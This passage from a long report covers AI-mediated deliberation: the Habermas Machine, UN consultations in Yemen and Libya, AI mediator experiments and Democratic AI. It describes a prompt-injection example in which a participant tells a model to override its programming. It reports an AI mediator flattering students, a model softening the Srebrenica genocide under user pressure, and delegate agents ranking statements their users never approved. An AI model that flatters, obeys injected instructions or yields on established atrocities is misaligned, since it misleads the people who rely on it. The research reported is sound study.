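Three further groups, 1,692 people in all, went through the full procedure. In the final choice, they preferred the revised statement to the first one in 68%, 64% and 66% of cases. To check whether people favoured the revision only because it came later and they had put work into it, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank two kinds of revised statement, one that the machine wrote using the critiques and one that it wrote without them. The participants ranked the first kind higher, so the content of their critiques had made a difference.

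The researchers also asked whether people's views had moved closer together. They measured "group agreement", the gap between the percentage of members who support a position and the percentage who oppose it. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60, and unanimity scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after the procedure. One person joining the majority adds 40 points, so this is roughly the rise we would see if that happened in one group out of five. In the first of the three sets of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

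In a comparison experiment, 372 people rated one another's opinions instead of statements by the machine, and group agreement did not change. This suggests that reading other people's views is not enough to increase agreement. It does not show that the machine does better than conversation, because these participants could not answer or question one another either. An exploratory analysis also found that people's views converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The convergence may therefore come from mediation itself, whether by a person or a machine.

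Participants said their view had moved towards the group's in 30% of rounds and stayed the same in 60%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the group's final statement over their own original paragraph as the better expression of what they now thought. Many seem to have found a better wording for a view they already held, or a text broad enough to include it.

### How much weight the minority got

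To measure whose views a statement reflected, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. For each question, they drew a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" and placed every opinion and statement along it. They then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions would need to produce the group statement's position.

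The minority made up 29% of the group on average. Its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. This is probably because the winning first statement pleased the majority, so the minority had more complaints, and the revision took account of them. People generally preferred the revisions, so the majority doesn't seem to have minded the minority's extra weight.

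Whether 0.36 is fairer than 0.29 depends on what a group statement is for. A report of what the group thinks should probably be proportional, but a text that everyone has to live with may need to give more weight to people who would otherwise reject it. The measure is also crude, because a statement can fall halfway between yes and no without including any of the minority's reasons. The outside raters did not judge the machine to be better at including the minority's view.

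The text moved towards the minority, but people's own opinions moved, on balance, towards the majority. Support for the majority's position grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, and support for the minority's in 20 to 26%. The researchers looked for signs that groups shifted because the machine had shown them more statements on the majority's side, but found none. A critic could argue that the extra weight given to the minority's views is a courtesy that makes it easier for the minority to give in. A defender could reply that support for the minority's position grew in at least a fifth of rounds, which would be unlikely if the machine only favoured the larger side.

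### A virtual citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen at random to resemble the population and discuss public policy. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits such groups, found 200 people representative of the UK by age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and used the machine to discuss nine questions in small groups. They approved of the statements as much as the earlier participants had, and group agreement also rose.

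Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could check whether separate groups' views shifted in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. The share of participants who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Support for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions also increased, though the evidence for these increases was weaker. Views on Brexit did not change.

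Parallel movement like this could mean that different groups had found the same good reasons, or that the same machine had pushed them all the same way. The political slant of language models is a well-known concern. The team checked whether groups that saw more statements favouring a position were more likely to move towards it, and found no significant relationship, but with so few groups the test could have missed a modest effect. The assembly also had no comparison group that discussed the questions without the machine, and it left out the expert testimony that real assemblies usually hear.

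### Whether agreement is deliberation

The most common objection to the Habermas Machine is that it produces agreement without real deliberation. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes this objection in *Computation and Deliberation* on BLOG@CACM. He asks readers to imagine citizens in separate pods who make policy by communicating only with the machine. In his view, people who deliberate also learn to trust and respect their opponents, partly through the friction that the machine removes. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to think better of one another, so a successful statement might be a compromise in wording that leaves the conflict unchanged.

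Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design contains a narrow theory of democracy. On this view, it overvalues agreement, moves participation into a private space and leaves people only to produce and rate opinions. The name is also open to dispute. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around consensus. The machine is organised around that goal because it is trained to maximise endorsement.

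In the Knight Institute essay, the DeepMind team answers that "common ground" doesn't require everyone to hold the same view. A statement can record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, and so set the agenda for a later discussion. The team accepts that people who never meet are unlikely to build trust or empathy, but considers it an open question whether a good proposal requires either. It also points out that privacy protects people from social pressure, and that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints.

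The reply is strongest where a group needs a text, such as a contract or a party platform, because the group then mainly wants a mediator to produce a draft that everyone can sign. It is weaker where the purpose is for opponents to understand each other, because the team's only evidence of that is what participants said in a survey. The machine can write a statement about disagreement, but its training favours such a statement only when people are likely to endorse it.

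Researchers can measure more than agreement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have tested on 19 citizens' assemblies and similar events. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies, before and after they deliberate. The index is high when pairs of participants agree about the policies about as much as they agree about the considerations. A group can score well without consensus if its members share an understanding of how reasons connect to conclusions. A group could also come to agree without improving its score, and critics suspect that this happens with the Habermas Machine. An experiment that gave the machine's users this questionnaire would test that suspicion.

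### False beliefs and dishonest participants

The machine does not check facts. If four people in a group wrongly believe that crime is rising, a statement that repeats the error may well win the election, and the group's endorsement will make the error look more credible. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. They compare this with other democratic processes and recommend using the machine only as part of a larger process with a balanced group of participants.

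The team later proposed that, before the group stage, an AI assistant could answer each person's questions from a set of vetted sources, or participants could attach corrections to one another's claims, much as users of the social network X do with Community Notes. The essay warns that such help could become "cooking the books" if it silenced minority views. Organisers of human citizens' assemblies face the same problem when they choose which experts to invite. Whoever runs the assistant would choose its sources, a choice nobody has to defend now because the machine has none.

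The system also relies on people writing what they really think. Someone who would be content with a local trial might write that nothing less than votes at 16 in every election is acceptable, hoping to pull the compromise that way. People could also exaggerate in their critiques. If revisions tend to favour those who were unhappy with the first draft, participants may gain by sounding unhappy. The DeepMind team concedes that participants could learn to manipulate the result after using the system repeatedly, and that its complexity makes the effects hard to predict. The team calls for deliberate attempts to break the system and for research on rules that encourage honesty, but this leaves the problem largely unsolved. The Habermas Machine has no guarantee comparable to that of Adjusted Winner, which ensures that an honest side gets at least half of its points.

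A cruder way to cheat is prompt injection, in which a participant hides instructions to the language model in what is supposed to be an opinion. In an example from the thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), five people answer whether Scotland should leave the UK, and one of them tells the model to override its programming and explain why leaving would be beneficial. The thesis found that ordinary language models asked to write consensus statements were widely vulnerable to manipulative input, especially when opinion was evenly divided, and that defences helped.

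The thesis did not test the Habermas Machine. The machine's design should give some protection, because other members vote on the statements and can criticise a biased one. But if an attack affected every statement, they would have nothing better to vote for, and if it changed the statements only slightly, they might not notice.

### Equality, participation and deliberation at scale

Achieving any two of political equality, wide participation and careful deliberation tends to weaken the third, a problem the political scientist James Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. A national vote is equal and open to everyone, but voters need not think hard. An online forum allows wide participation and discussion, but organised groups can dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives its members equal chances and time to think, but involves very few people.

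On participation, the DeepMind team points out that a human mediator can combine five opinions but not a thousand, whereas newer language models can read a thousand at once. In the essay, the team also suggests working in layers: a thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements ten at a time, and combine the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage, which would make mistakes easier to find than in a single summary of a thousand texts.

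Layers could also hide a minority's view. Suppose that at every table three people out of ten hold a certain view and each table's statement follows its majority. None of the 100 statements that go forward would mention the view, although 300 residents hold it. The machine's extra weight for minorities might prevent this, but the evidence for that weight comes from groups of five, where one critique is a fifth of the total. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several language models summarise 300 opinions on each of a range of topics, and found that all of them represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The favourable finding from small groups may therefore not carry over to larger ones, but the study does not show how the Habermas Machine would do with 300 people, because the models it tested had no critique round or simulated election.

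Equality also depends on the reward model predicting everyone's preferences equally well. The team warns that its predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English, which would make their ballots in the simulated election less accurate. The team proposes letting participants see and correct the rankings that the model predicts for them.

Another problem, as the essay itself warns, is that seeking endorsement from a large, varied population could lead to "short, bland statements". *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) gives a small-scale example of the choice between a clear statement and one that everyone can accept. The question was whether we live in a golden age of democracy. One contributor thought that such an age was long gone, and another that democracy was more widespread than ever. The Habermas Machine's statement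 said that democracy "is in danger worldwide", which is clear but much closer to the first opinion. A version that relied on instructions to a language model called the idea "complex and contentious", which both contributors could accept because it didn't commit them to a position.

### From a statement to a decision

A group that endorses a statement has not yet decided what to do. Someone still has to turn "we should lower the voting age gradually" into a law with dates, and people who agreed on the statement may disagree about the dates. The DeepMind team presents this limit as intentional. In the essay, the machine's texts are proposals for people to criticise, change and approve or reject before a vote or negotiation. The team leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if real political interests were at stake.

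This keeps the machine within mediation but doesn't prevent others from misusing the result. Bakker and colleagues warned that someone might present a consensus statement as the unanimous view of a group, or use it to justify an action the group never approved. A government that had commissioned the statement would have an incentive to do so. People may also avoid deliberations run by AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The participants were reacting to the idea and had not seen any statements, so they might change their minds if they took part.

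*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users, who don't need to be present. Michiel Bakker, one of the lead developers of the Habermas Machine, is a co-author. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and can then join discussions without asking. It writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement and recalculates the result whenever anything changes. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents.

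The agents' opinions were more alike than those the system wrote after interviewing a user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Flechtner found a similar lack of variety in 1,980 simulated discussions among groups of five language-model agents. The agents were as respectful and as ready to give reasons as human participants, but they started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Their views also moved further apart as they talked, while people's views usually move closer together. Agents like these are therefore a poor substitute for the divided groups that a mediator is supposed to help.

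Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two other language models as judges. The site's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents' views. But when the judges rated how readily a policymaker could act on those statements, their average scores were only 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale. A single language model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but represented the agents' views less consistently. This trade-off is hard to avoid, because naming a deadline or a responsible official gives somebody a reason to object.

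Users can correct what their agents say, which is supposed to keep people in charge. Eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site had ever revised one. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the reward model's predictions only decided which statements people would see, and the people then ranked those statements themselves. On Habermolt, the agents' rankings decide the winner, including rankings that users have never looked at or approved.

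## AI in peace talks and live conflicts

In real conflicts, mediators have used AI mainly to collect opinions from large numbers of people and to search documents. The United Nations has run AI-assisted consultations in Yemen and Libya. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) describes Akord.ai, a chatbot about Sudan that an NGO trained on 1,500 documents. *AI and future mediation*, by the peacebuilding charity Conciliation Resources, goes further and suggests that AI could extract each side's position from reports and verbatim records and find where the positions overlap. Fewer people have tried using AI during a war to do what the Habermas Machine does, which is to draft a text for a divided group to accept. One such attempt involved people on both sides who already wanted peace.

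### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil-society groups, used AI to look for demands that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could make together. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe the project in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. They call their account a case study rather than research because the project aimed to help the peacebuilders and offered little chance to run controlled tests. Konya works at Remesh, whose online platform the project used, and Michiel Bakker of the Habermas Machine team is a co-author.

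The organisers divided participants into three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not identify fully with either of the others. Each side first held its own dialogue, with about 100 people in all. About 120 people then joined a dialogue across the three sides. The Israeli Jews went first because the organisers thought the more powerful side should take the risk of starting without any encouraging signs from the others.

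In the separate dialogues, people listed "red lines", meaning things they would not accept from the other side and things they would not do themselves. The lists matched fairly well. For example, Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. One Israeli red line was justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. Some people worried that this would rule out any discussion of why the attack happened, so a small group of Israelis and Palestinians agreed that people could explain what caused it but not claim that it was morally right. This agreement, which they reached by talking to one another, may have helped the joint dialogue as much as the software did.

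The joint dialogue had five steps:

1. Participants typed anonymous answers to questions in Hebrew, Arabic or English, and voted on a selection of other people's answers. Google Translate put each answer into all three languages.
2. A program estimated how each person would have voted on the answers they had not seen.
3. Two formulas picked out answers that seemed to have support on every side.
4. GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, listed the separate ideas in these answers and wrote a short statement for each, keeping the participants' wording where possible. Native speakers checked the drafts, and a panel from all sides had to consider them fair.
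5. Participants rated their agreement with every statement and ranked the statements. This final vote used no AI.

The first formula takes the percentage of each side that agrees with an answer and scores the answer by the lowest. Suppose that 60 Israeli Jews, 40 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 20 Palestinian citizens of Israel vote on two answers. Answer A wins 95%, 60% and 90% of the three groups, and answer B wins 80%, 75% and 80%. A has more supporters, 99 against 94, but B ranks higher because its lowest percentage is 75%, compared with 60% for A. The formula resembles the Rawlsian rule in the Habermas Machine's predecessor, but applies to whole sides instead of individuals. A side therefore can't increase its influence by bringing more people.

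The second formula is the one that X uses to decide which Community Notes to show. It predicts how person *p* will vote on statement *s*:

vote ≈ μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ · fₛ

Here μ is how readily people agree in general, iₚ is how readily this person agrees, and iₛ is the statement's appeal to everyone. The last term is high when the person and the statement lean the same way on the main disagreement. A statement that only one side likes gets its votes through the last term, so the organisers looked for statements with a high iₛ and a lean close to zero. They added this formula as a safeguard because the first formula can reject a good answer after one mistaken prediction about one small group.

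The organisers published ten statements, five for world leaders and five for people living in the region:

| Audience | Statement, in brief | Lowest agreement on any side |
|---|---|---|
| World leaders | Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| World leaders | Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
| World leaders | Create a fund to lay the ground for a full solution | 93% |
| World leaders | Include civil society in peace discussions | 94% |
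| World leaders | Form a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |
| Residents | Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Residents | Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |
| Residents | Press governments to stop fighting and negotiate | 92% |
| Residents | Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Residents | Build a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

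All three sides ranked the ceasefire and the release of hostages first among the demands to world leaders. The five demands went into a joint letter for the Alliance to use in its advocacy. Because people voted on the final wording, the percentages don't depend on the accuracy of the program's estimates or of GPT-4's interpretations.

The percentages are weak evidence of what Israelis and Palestinians in general think, because the participants were volunteers who already worked for peace. Many of the settlers, refugees and students whom Ginges and colleagues surveyed would have refused any trade. A demand to end the occupation that 84% of peacebuilders on every side support might win over very few of those settlers. According to Konya and colleagues, the prevailing view in early 2024 was that even the peacebuilders were unlikely to find meaningful common ground. The project seems to have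 helped potential allies work together while the war was dividing them, but it did not try to persuade opponents.

The ten statements also leave out borders, Jerusalem and refugees, which any peace treaty would have to settle. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by agreement favours bland statements, and they propose developing a measure of concreteness to offset this. The statement about occupation and settlements, one of the most pointed on the list, has the lowest support. The researchers did not publish results for each side, or any statements not meant for outside use, because someone might have used them to stir up division. This is a sensible precaution in a war, but outsiders cannot see which proposals failed.

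AI's main contribution was speed. Agreeing on joint wording in a politically sensitive process can take months, but here drafting took hours, which left time for four rounds. Without a comparison group, though, nobody can tell whether the same people would have agreed on the same demands in face-to-face talks.

### Mass consultations in Yemen and Libya

The UN had used Remesh earlier to consult larger groups while its envoys mediated between warring parties. On 8 and 9 June 2020, the office of Martin Griffiths, the UN envoy for Yemen (OSESGY), held three hours of online discussion with more than 500 Yemenis, mostly from civil-society organisations. (A later account from the office, reposted by InsuranceNewsNet as *Concerns and hopes of Yemenis at heart of UN plans*, puts the number at over 650.) OSESGY's *UN Special Envoy's office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (2020)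 reports that 95% of participants thought an effective response to the coronavirus required a nationwide ceasefire. It also reports that 99% considered paying civil servants' salaries important and urgent, and 85% said the same of resuming peace talks.

This was the first use of the technology in an active UN mediation. The technology lets one official put a question to as many as 1,000 people and see an analysis of their replies at once. In OSESGY's *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, two participants describe the consultation. Ahmed Baider, a journalist, said that people talked freely because they were anonymous, but that the slow internet made it hard to keep up. Muna Luqman, who founded the organisation Food4Humanity, also welcomed the consultation, but said that most of the open questions disappeared before she could send an answer.

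Luqman was more critical of the peace process itself. It was designed to produce an agreement between two parties, and she thought excluding everyone else was the main threat to peace. She also complained that nobody had properly monitored the earlier Stockholm agreement. The salaries that 99% of participants had called urgent were still unpaid when she spoke.

In January 2021, Stephanie Williams, the UN's acting envoy for Libya, held a similar dialogue with 1,000 Libyans. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021), a statement from the UN mission there, reports that 76% wanted national elections on 24 December that year. Participants also feared obstruction from what they called the "status quo" party. Williams promised to use the results in every part of the UN-run talks. The elections did not take place on that date. Dispatch Risk's *Libya* (2025) reports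 that a UN plan of August 2025 still aimed to establish an electoral framework and unify state institutions, among other goals.

These dialogues came too late to shape the Libyan ceasefire, although some reports credit them with it. The parties signed the ceasefire on 23 October 2020, almost three months before the dialogue with 1,000 people. An earlier online dialogue with Williams, announced in Libya Herald's *UNSMIL launches Libyan Political Dialogue Forum interactive platform* (2020), was due to take place a week after the signing. Yet EnterpriseAM, a news outlet, writes that negotiators took the Libyan public's answers into the ceasefire talks, and it refers to "the resulting ceasefire". The consultations may have influenced what UN envoys proposed later, but the published results do not link any clause of an agreement to them.

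They also missed many people. According to Chitral News, roughly half of the Libyans who signed on were still writing answers at the end of conversations that lasted up to 90 minutes. Ali Altiok, a peace researcher who interviewed participants in both countries, called the evidence of benefits "thin". In 2023 he presented preliminary findings, in *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*, that the dialogues worsened the effects of unequal internet access and created new risks to privacy. His summary gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how common these problems were.

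Wählisch and Kufus (2025), in *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, draw on their own work with such tools at the UN and at CMI, a Finnish peace foundation. They recommend using AI to analyse what people say and to reach people outside the negotiations, but not to replace the meetings. They think opponents build trust gradually, through contact and by acknowledging past harms, and that trying to automate or speed up this process would undermine it.

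The UN has since consulted Libyans on a larger scale. UNSMIL says virtual dialogues and online surveys reached 10,451 people during the Structured Dialogue, a forum of about 120 Libyans that finished in June 2026. The forum's recommendations are advisory, according to a Xinhua news agency report carried by New Kerala (2026).

### Experiments with AI mediators

Researchers cannot assign mediators to wars at random, so controlled experiments use smaller disputes. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer claimed to have received the wrong jersey, the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. The two sides had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies. Each side divided 100 points among these issues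 beforehand, much as in Adjusted Winner, and sellers earned a larger bonus for getting what they had said they wanted most.

Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one and some had none. The human mediators were untrained people recruited online. The AI mediator consisted of two OpenAI models, a small one that decided after each message whether to step in and a larger one that wrote the mediator's messages. Both kinds of mediator had access to how the two sides had assigned their points.

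| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58% |

These differences are not statistically significant. If the type of mediator made no difference, gaps at least this large would still appear about half the time (*p* = 0.53).

Hale and Gratch also tested whether mediators helped the two sides find trades that benefited both. Such trades exist when the sides care about different issues. The buyer always put 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping its review. Imagine a seller who puts 70 points on having that review removed and 10 on each of the other issues. If the seller gives the refund and the buyer removes the review, they get 57 and 70 points from these two issues. If they do the reverse, they get 14 and 10. The researchers measured this potential for trades as

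1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

where b and s are the lists of points that the buyer and seller assigned. The measure is 0 when the two sides have the same priorities and 1 when they care about entirely different issues. The imagined seller scores about 0.59. A seller with the average priorities of the people in the experiment would score only about 0.08, because most of them also cared a great deal about the refund.

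As the potential for trades rose, sellers did better with the AI mediator than with a human one. The two sides' combined points showed the same pattern, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056, just above 0.05). The AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities and the human mediators at 7%, which probably explains the effect if it is real. This analysis compared the AI only with human mediators, so it does not show that an AI mediator finds more trades than the two sides would alone.

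The negativity of sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI stepped in, but did not change significantly after a human did. The negativity measure combined anger, sadness and fear, as scored by another language model. When people rated a sample of the messages, their ratings correlated moderately with the model's for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The buyer in every dispute was also a language model, and two angry people might respond quite differently to an AI mediator. Trained mediators would also be harder for the AI to outperform.

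Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, studied an earlier stage, in which a mediator talks to each party alone before the parties meet. They cite a survey in which 34% of mediators in civil cases and 61% in family cases skipped substantive conversations at this stage. In their first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to an AI system for eight to ten minutes, and eighteen talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups. The AI's average error in inferring what each student wanted was 36% lower than the human mediators'.

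The AI also flattered students, affirming what they had said in about 37% of its messages, compared with 19% for the mediators. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterward, while those who talked to a mediator rated them as less important. This suggests that the AI was making students more stubborn before any negotiation began. In a second study of 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the system to challenge vague answers and ask how the roommates might see things. The share of its messages that affirmed the student fell to 17%, but the increase in trust was no longer significant. Nobody in either study went on to negotiate, so the effect on agreements is unknown.

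### Answers that could make a conflict worse

A language model can do harm in a conflict even when nobody has asked it to mediate, for instance by giving a journalist or an aid worker a misleading summary. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Each configuration went through 90 conversations about conflicts in places such as Ukraine, Myanmar and South Sudan, and the simulated user asked three times in each conversation. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a failure. A failing answer might treat genocide denial as a legitimate view or mislead someone making decisions in a fragile country.

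Failure rates ranged from 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for xAI's Grok 4. They rose sharply when the user pressed for "balance" on atrocities for which courts or strong evidence had established who was responsible. Under this pressure, five of the nine configurations failed in 80% to 100% of conversations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning switched on, failed in 7%, the same as without the pressure.

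In one conversation, a user asked Grok 4 to revise a summary of the 1995 Srebrenica massacre so that it treated whether the massacre was a genocide as an open question, although international courts have ruled that it was. The model removed the word "genocide" from the title and described the legal ruling as one perspective among others. In another conversation, a supposed aid worker used a slur for the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, and suggested that their identity was a false claim. Grok 4 did not object, and added that Myanmar's government does not recognise the name "Rohingya".

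Kryshtal measured how bad the answers were, but not their effect on any conflict. The tests were in English, and the figures for pressure seem to rest on only fifteen conversations per configuration. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models being tested. Its scores were consistent when it was run five times on the same conversations, but that doesn't show they were accurate. The study calibrated the scale using a sample of conversations scored by two peacebuilding practitioners. Even so, the gap between the best and worst models is too large for these problems to explain easily.

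The results point to a problem with using AI to draft joint statements. A system that looks for wording acceptable to both sides could easily choose "the Srebrenica events", because the side that denies the genocide would sign nothing stronger. Human mediators sometimes use vague terms to keep people talking, knowing what they leave out, which may be a reason to let an AI system do the same. But a reader who takes the text for a factual summary won't know what is missing. The Israeli and Palestinian facilitators handled the problem better by distinguishing between explaining an attack and justifying it.

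A model can also give the two sides different facts. Wählisch and Kufus cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, reported on average 34% fewer casualties from Israeli airstrikes when asked in Hebrew than in Arabic. Two delegations that prepared with such a model in their own languages would arrive with different casualty figures, even if its advice had no foreign-policy bias.

### AI on one side of the table

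Governments can also use AI to get a better deal. The Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev has said AI can draft diplomatic agreements and rework them to better reflect Russia's position. He did not say he had used AI in the talks on Ukraine, although some news outlets ran headlines claiming he had.

Diplomats have always redrafted treaties in their own side's favour. A language model would let them try hundreds of versions in an evening, including some that disadvantage the other side in ways it might not notice. It could also help them guess what the other side wants, which they would need to know to benefit from lying in the Adjusted Winner procedure. So far there is little evidence that a model can help in this way. Bergen and Kraus' system inferred students' priorities, but the students answered its questions openly, which an enemy's negotiators would not do.

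### What makes a war harder to settle

The people in the experiments could settle their own disagreements, but in a war a few leaders can block a settlement that most of the population wants. Zaptia (2020), in *UNSMIL's Williams warns against spoilers during her closing address*, reports that Williams, of the UN mission in Libya, was already worried about such people at the first virtual meeting of Libya's political forum. Consulting a thousand anonymous citizens can embarrass these leaders, but the citizens have no power to order a militia to stop fighting.

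The leaders would also have to accept an AI mediator. In Yemen and Libya, UN envoys mediated and AI sorted the public's answers. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders were not negotiating for their governments. None of these cases involved two warring parties accepting an AI mediator. WTOP's *How AI is helping groups in conflict zones* reports that peace organisations and technology companies are using AI to "help broker ceasefires", but that could mean helping a human mediator prepare.

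The need for secrecy is another obstacle. Negotiators need to try out concessions that would ruin them if their supporters found out, and Griffiths's office said its briefings to Yemeni groups had to protect the confidentiality of the talks. Hale and Gratch's AI mediator had access to how much each side cared about every issue. For an AI mediator to have the same advantage in a war, each government would have to reveal its real priorities to software that somebody else might control, at a time when hacking and espionage are routine. Individuals face risks as well. In *Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya*, an interview with Costa, Williams describes how online hate speech and disinformation put women negotiators in danger.

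Even when both sides want the same agreement, they may be unable to trust each other to keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Suppose a government and a rebel army are fighting over something worth 100 points. If the war goes on, the government expects to get 50 points and the rebels 30, while the fighting destroys the other 20. A deal that gives the government 60 and the rebels 40 would be better for both. But the deal requires the rebels to disarm, and the government could then attack again and take 85, leaving them with 10. The rebels can foresee this, so they keep their weapons and the war continues.

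An AI mediator could find the 60–40 split in seconds, but the rebels don't believe they would keep their 40. Outsiders can sometimes solve this. If foreign donors would withdraw aid worth 30 points from a government that broke the deal, attacking would leave the government with 55, less than the 60 it gets by keeping the deal. The AI could suggest such a clause and calculate how large the penalty must be. The rebels would still have to believe that the donors would withdraw the aid, and Luqman's complaint about the Stockholm agreement suggests that outside attention can fade quickly.

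Some parties also do better while talks drag on. An army may use a ceasefire to rearm, and an official who expects to lose an election has a reason to keep arguing about the electoral law, because he stays in office while negotiations continue. A mediator who produces a new draft each time the official objects makes it easier for him to go on objecting. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, by contrast, sellers who walked away lost their bonus, so nearly everyone had some reason to settle.

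## A redistribution rule trained to win votes

A mediator needs agreement on each settlement, and anyone who dislikes the terms can hold out. A group that regularly divides money can instead agree on one rule and apply it every time. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a rule that an AI system had learned by maximising predicted votes could win more votes than rules taken from political philosophy.

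### The game and three theories of justice

Each game has four players. In every round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending on the version. In a fifth version, all four receive 10. The richer player is chosen at random and keeps that role for the whole game. Each player privately puts some coins into a common fund and keeps the rest. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a rule then divides it among the players.

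Every contribution makes the group richer. But if the players share the fund equally, someone who puts in a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so each player does best by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

Koster and colleagues compared three rules, each a simplified version of a philosopher's view:

- **Strict egalitarian:** Everyone gets an equal share, whatever they put in. Kai Nielsen defended a radical form of justice as equality.
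- **Libertarian:** Each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution. Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to what they have fairly acquired, and that nobody should redistribute it to produce a preferred pattern.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** Payouts depend on the fraction of their own coins that players contribute. Ronald Dworkin held that people should answer for their choices, but not for the luck of their starting position.

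Suppose the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute 5, 2, 2 and 2. The fund is 11 × 1.6 = 17.6 coins. The liberal egalitarian rule divides it in proportion to the fraction of their coins that each player contributed. These fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5. The richer player gets 0.5/3.5 of the fund, or one-seventh, and each of the others gets two-sevenths.

| Rule | Richer player's payout | Each poorer player's payout |
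|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The three poorer players would vote for the liberal egalitarian rule if this were the only round. Over ten rounds, they also have to consider how the richer player will respond. This table shows what the richer player would end the round with, including coins kept back, if the others still put in everything:

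| Rule | Contributes 0 | Contributes 5 | Contributes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 12.4 | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| Libertarian | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 10 | 7.5 | 6.4 |

Only the libertarian rule gives the richer player a reason to contribute. If that player contributes nothing under the liberal egalitarian rule, each poorer player's payout falls from 5.0 coins to 3.2, which is what the libertarian rule would have given them.

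In an experiment with 756 people, behaviour broadly followed these incentives. The richer player's contributions fell over the rounds under equal sharing and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the other players were poorer. A popular rule would therefore have to favour the three poorer players without discouraging the richer player, who had most of the money, from contributing.

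### Training on imitation voters

The training had four steps:

1. The researchers collected about 4,000 sets of data from people who played pilot versions of the game under various rules.
2. They used the data to train virtual players. Each is a neural network that tracks what all four players have received, contributed and earned, and predicts how many coins one of them will contribute next.
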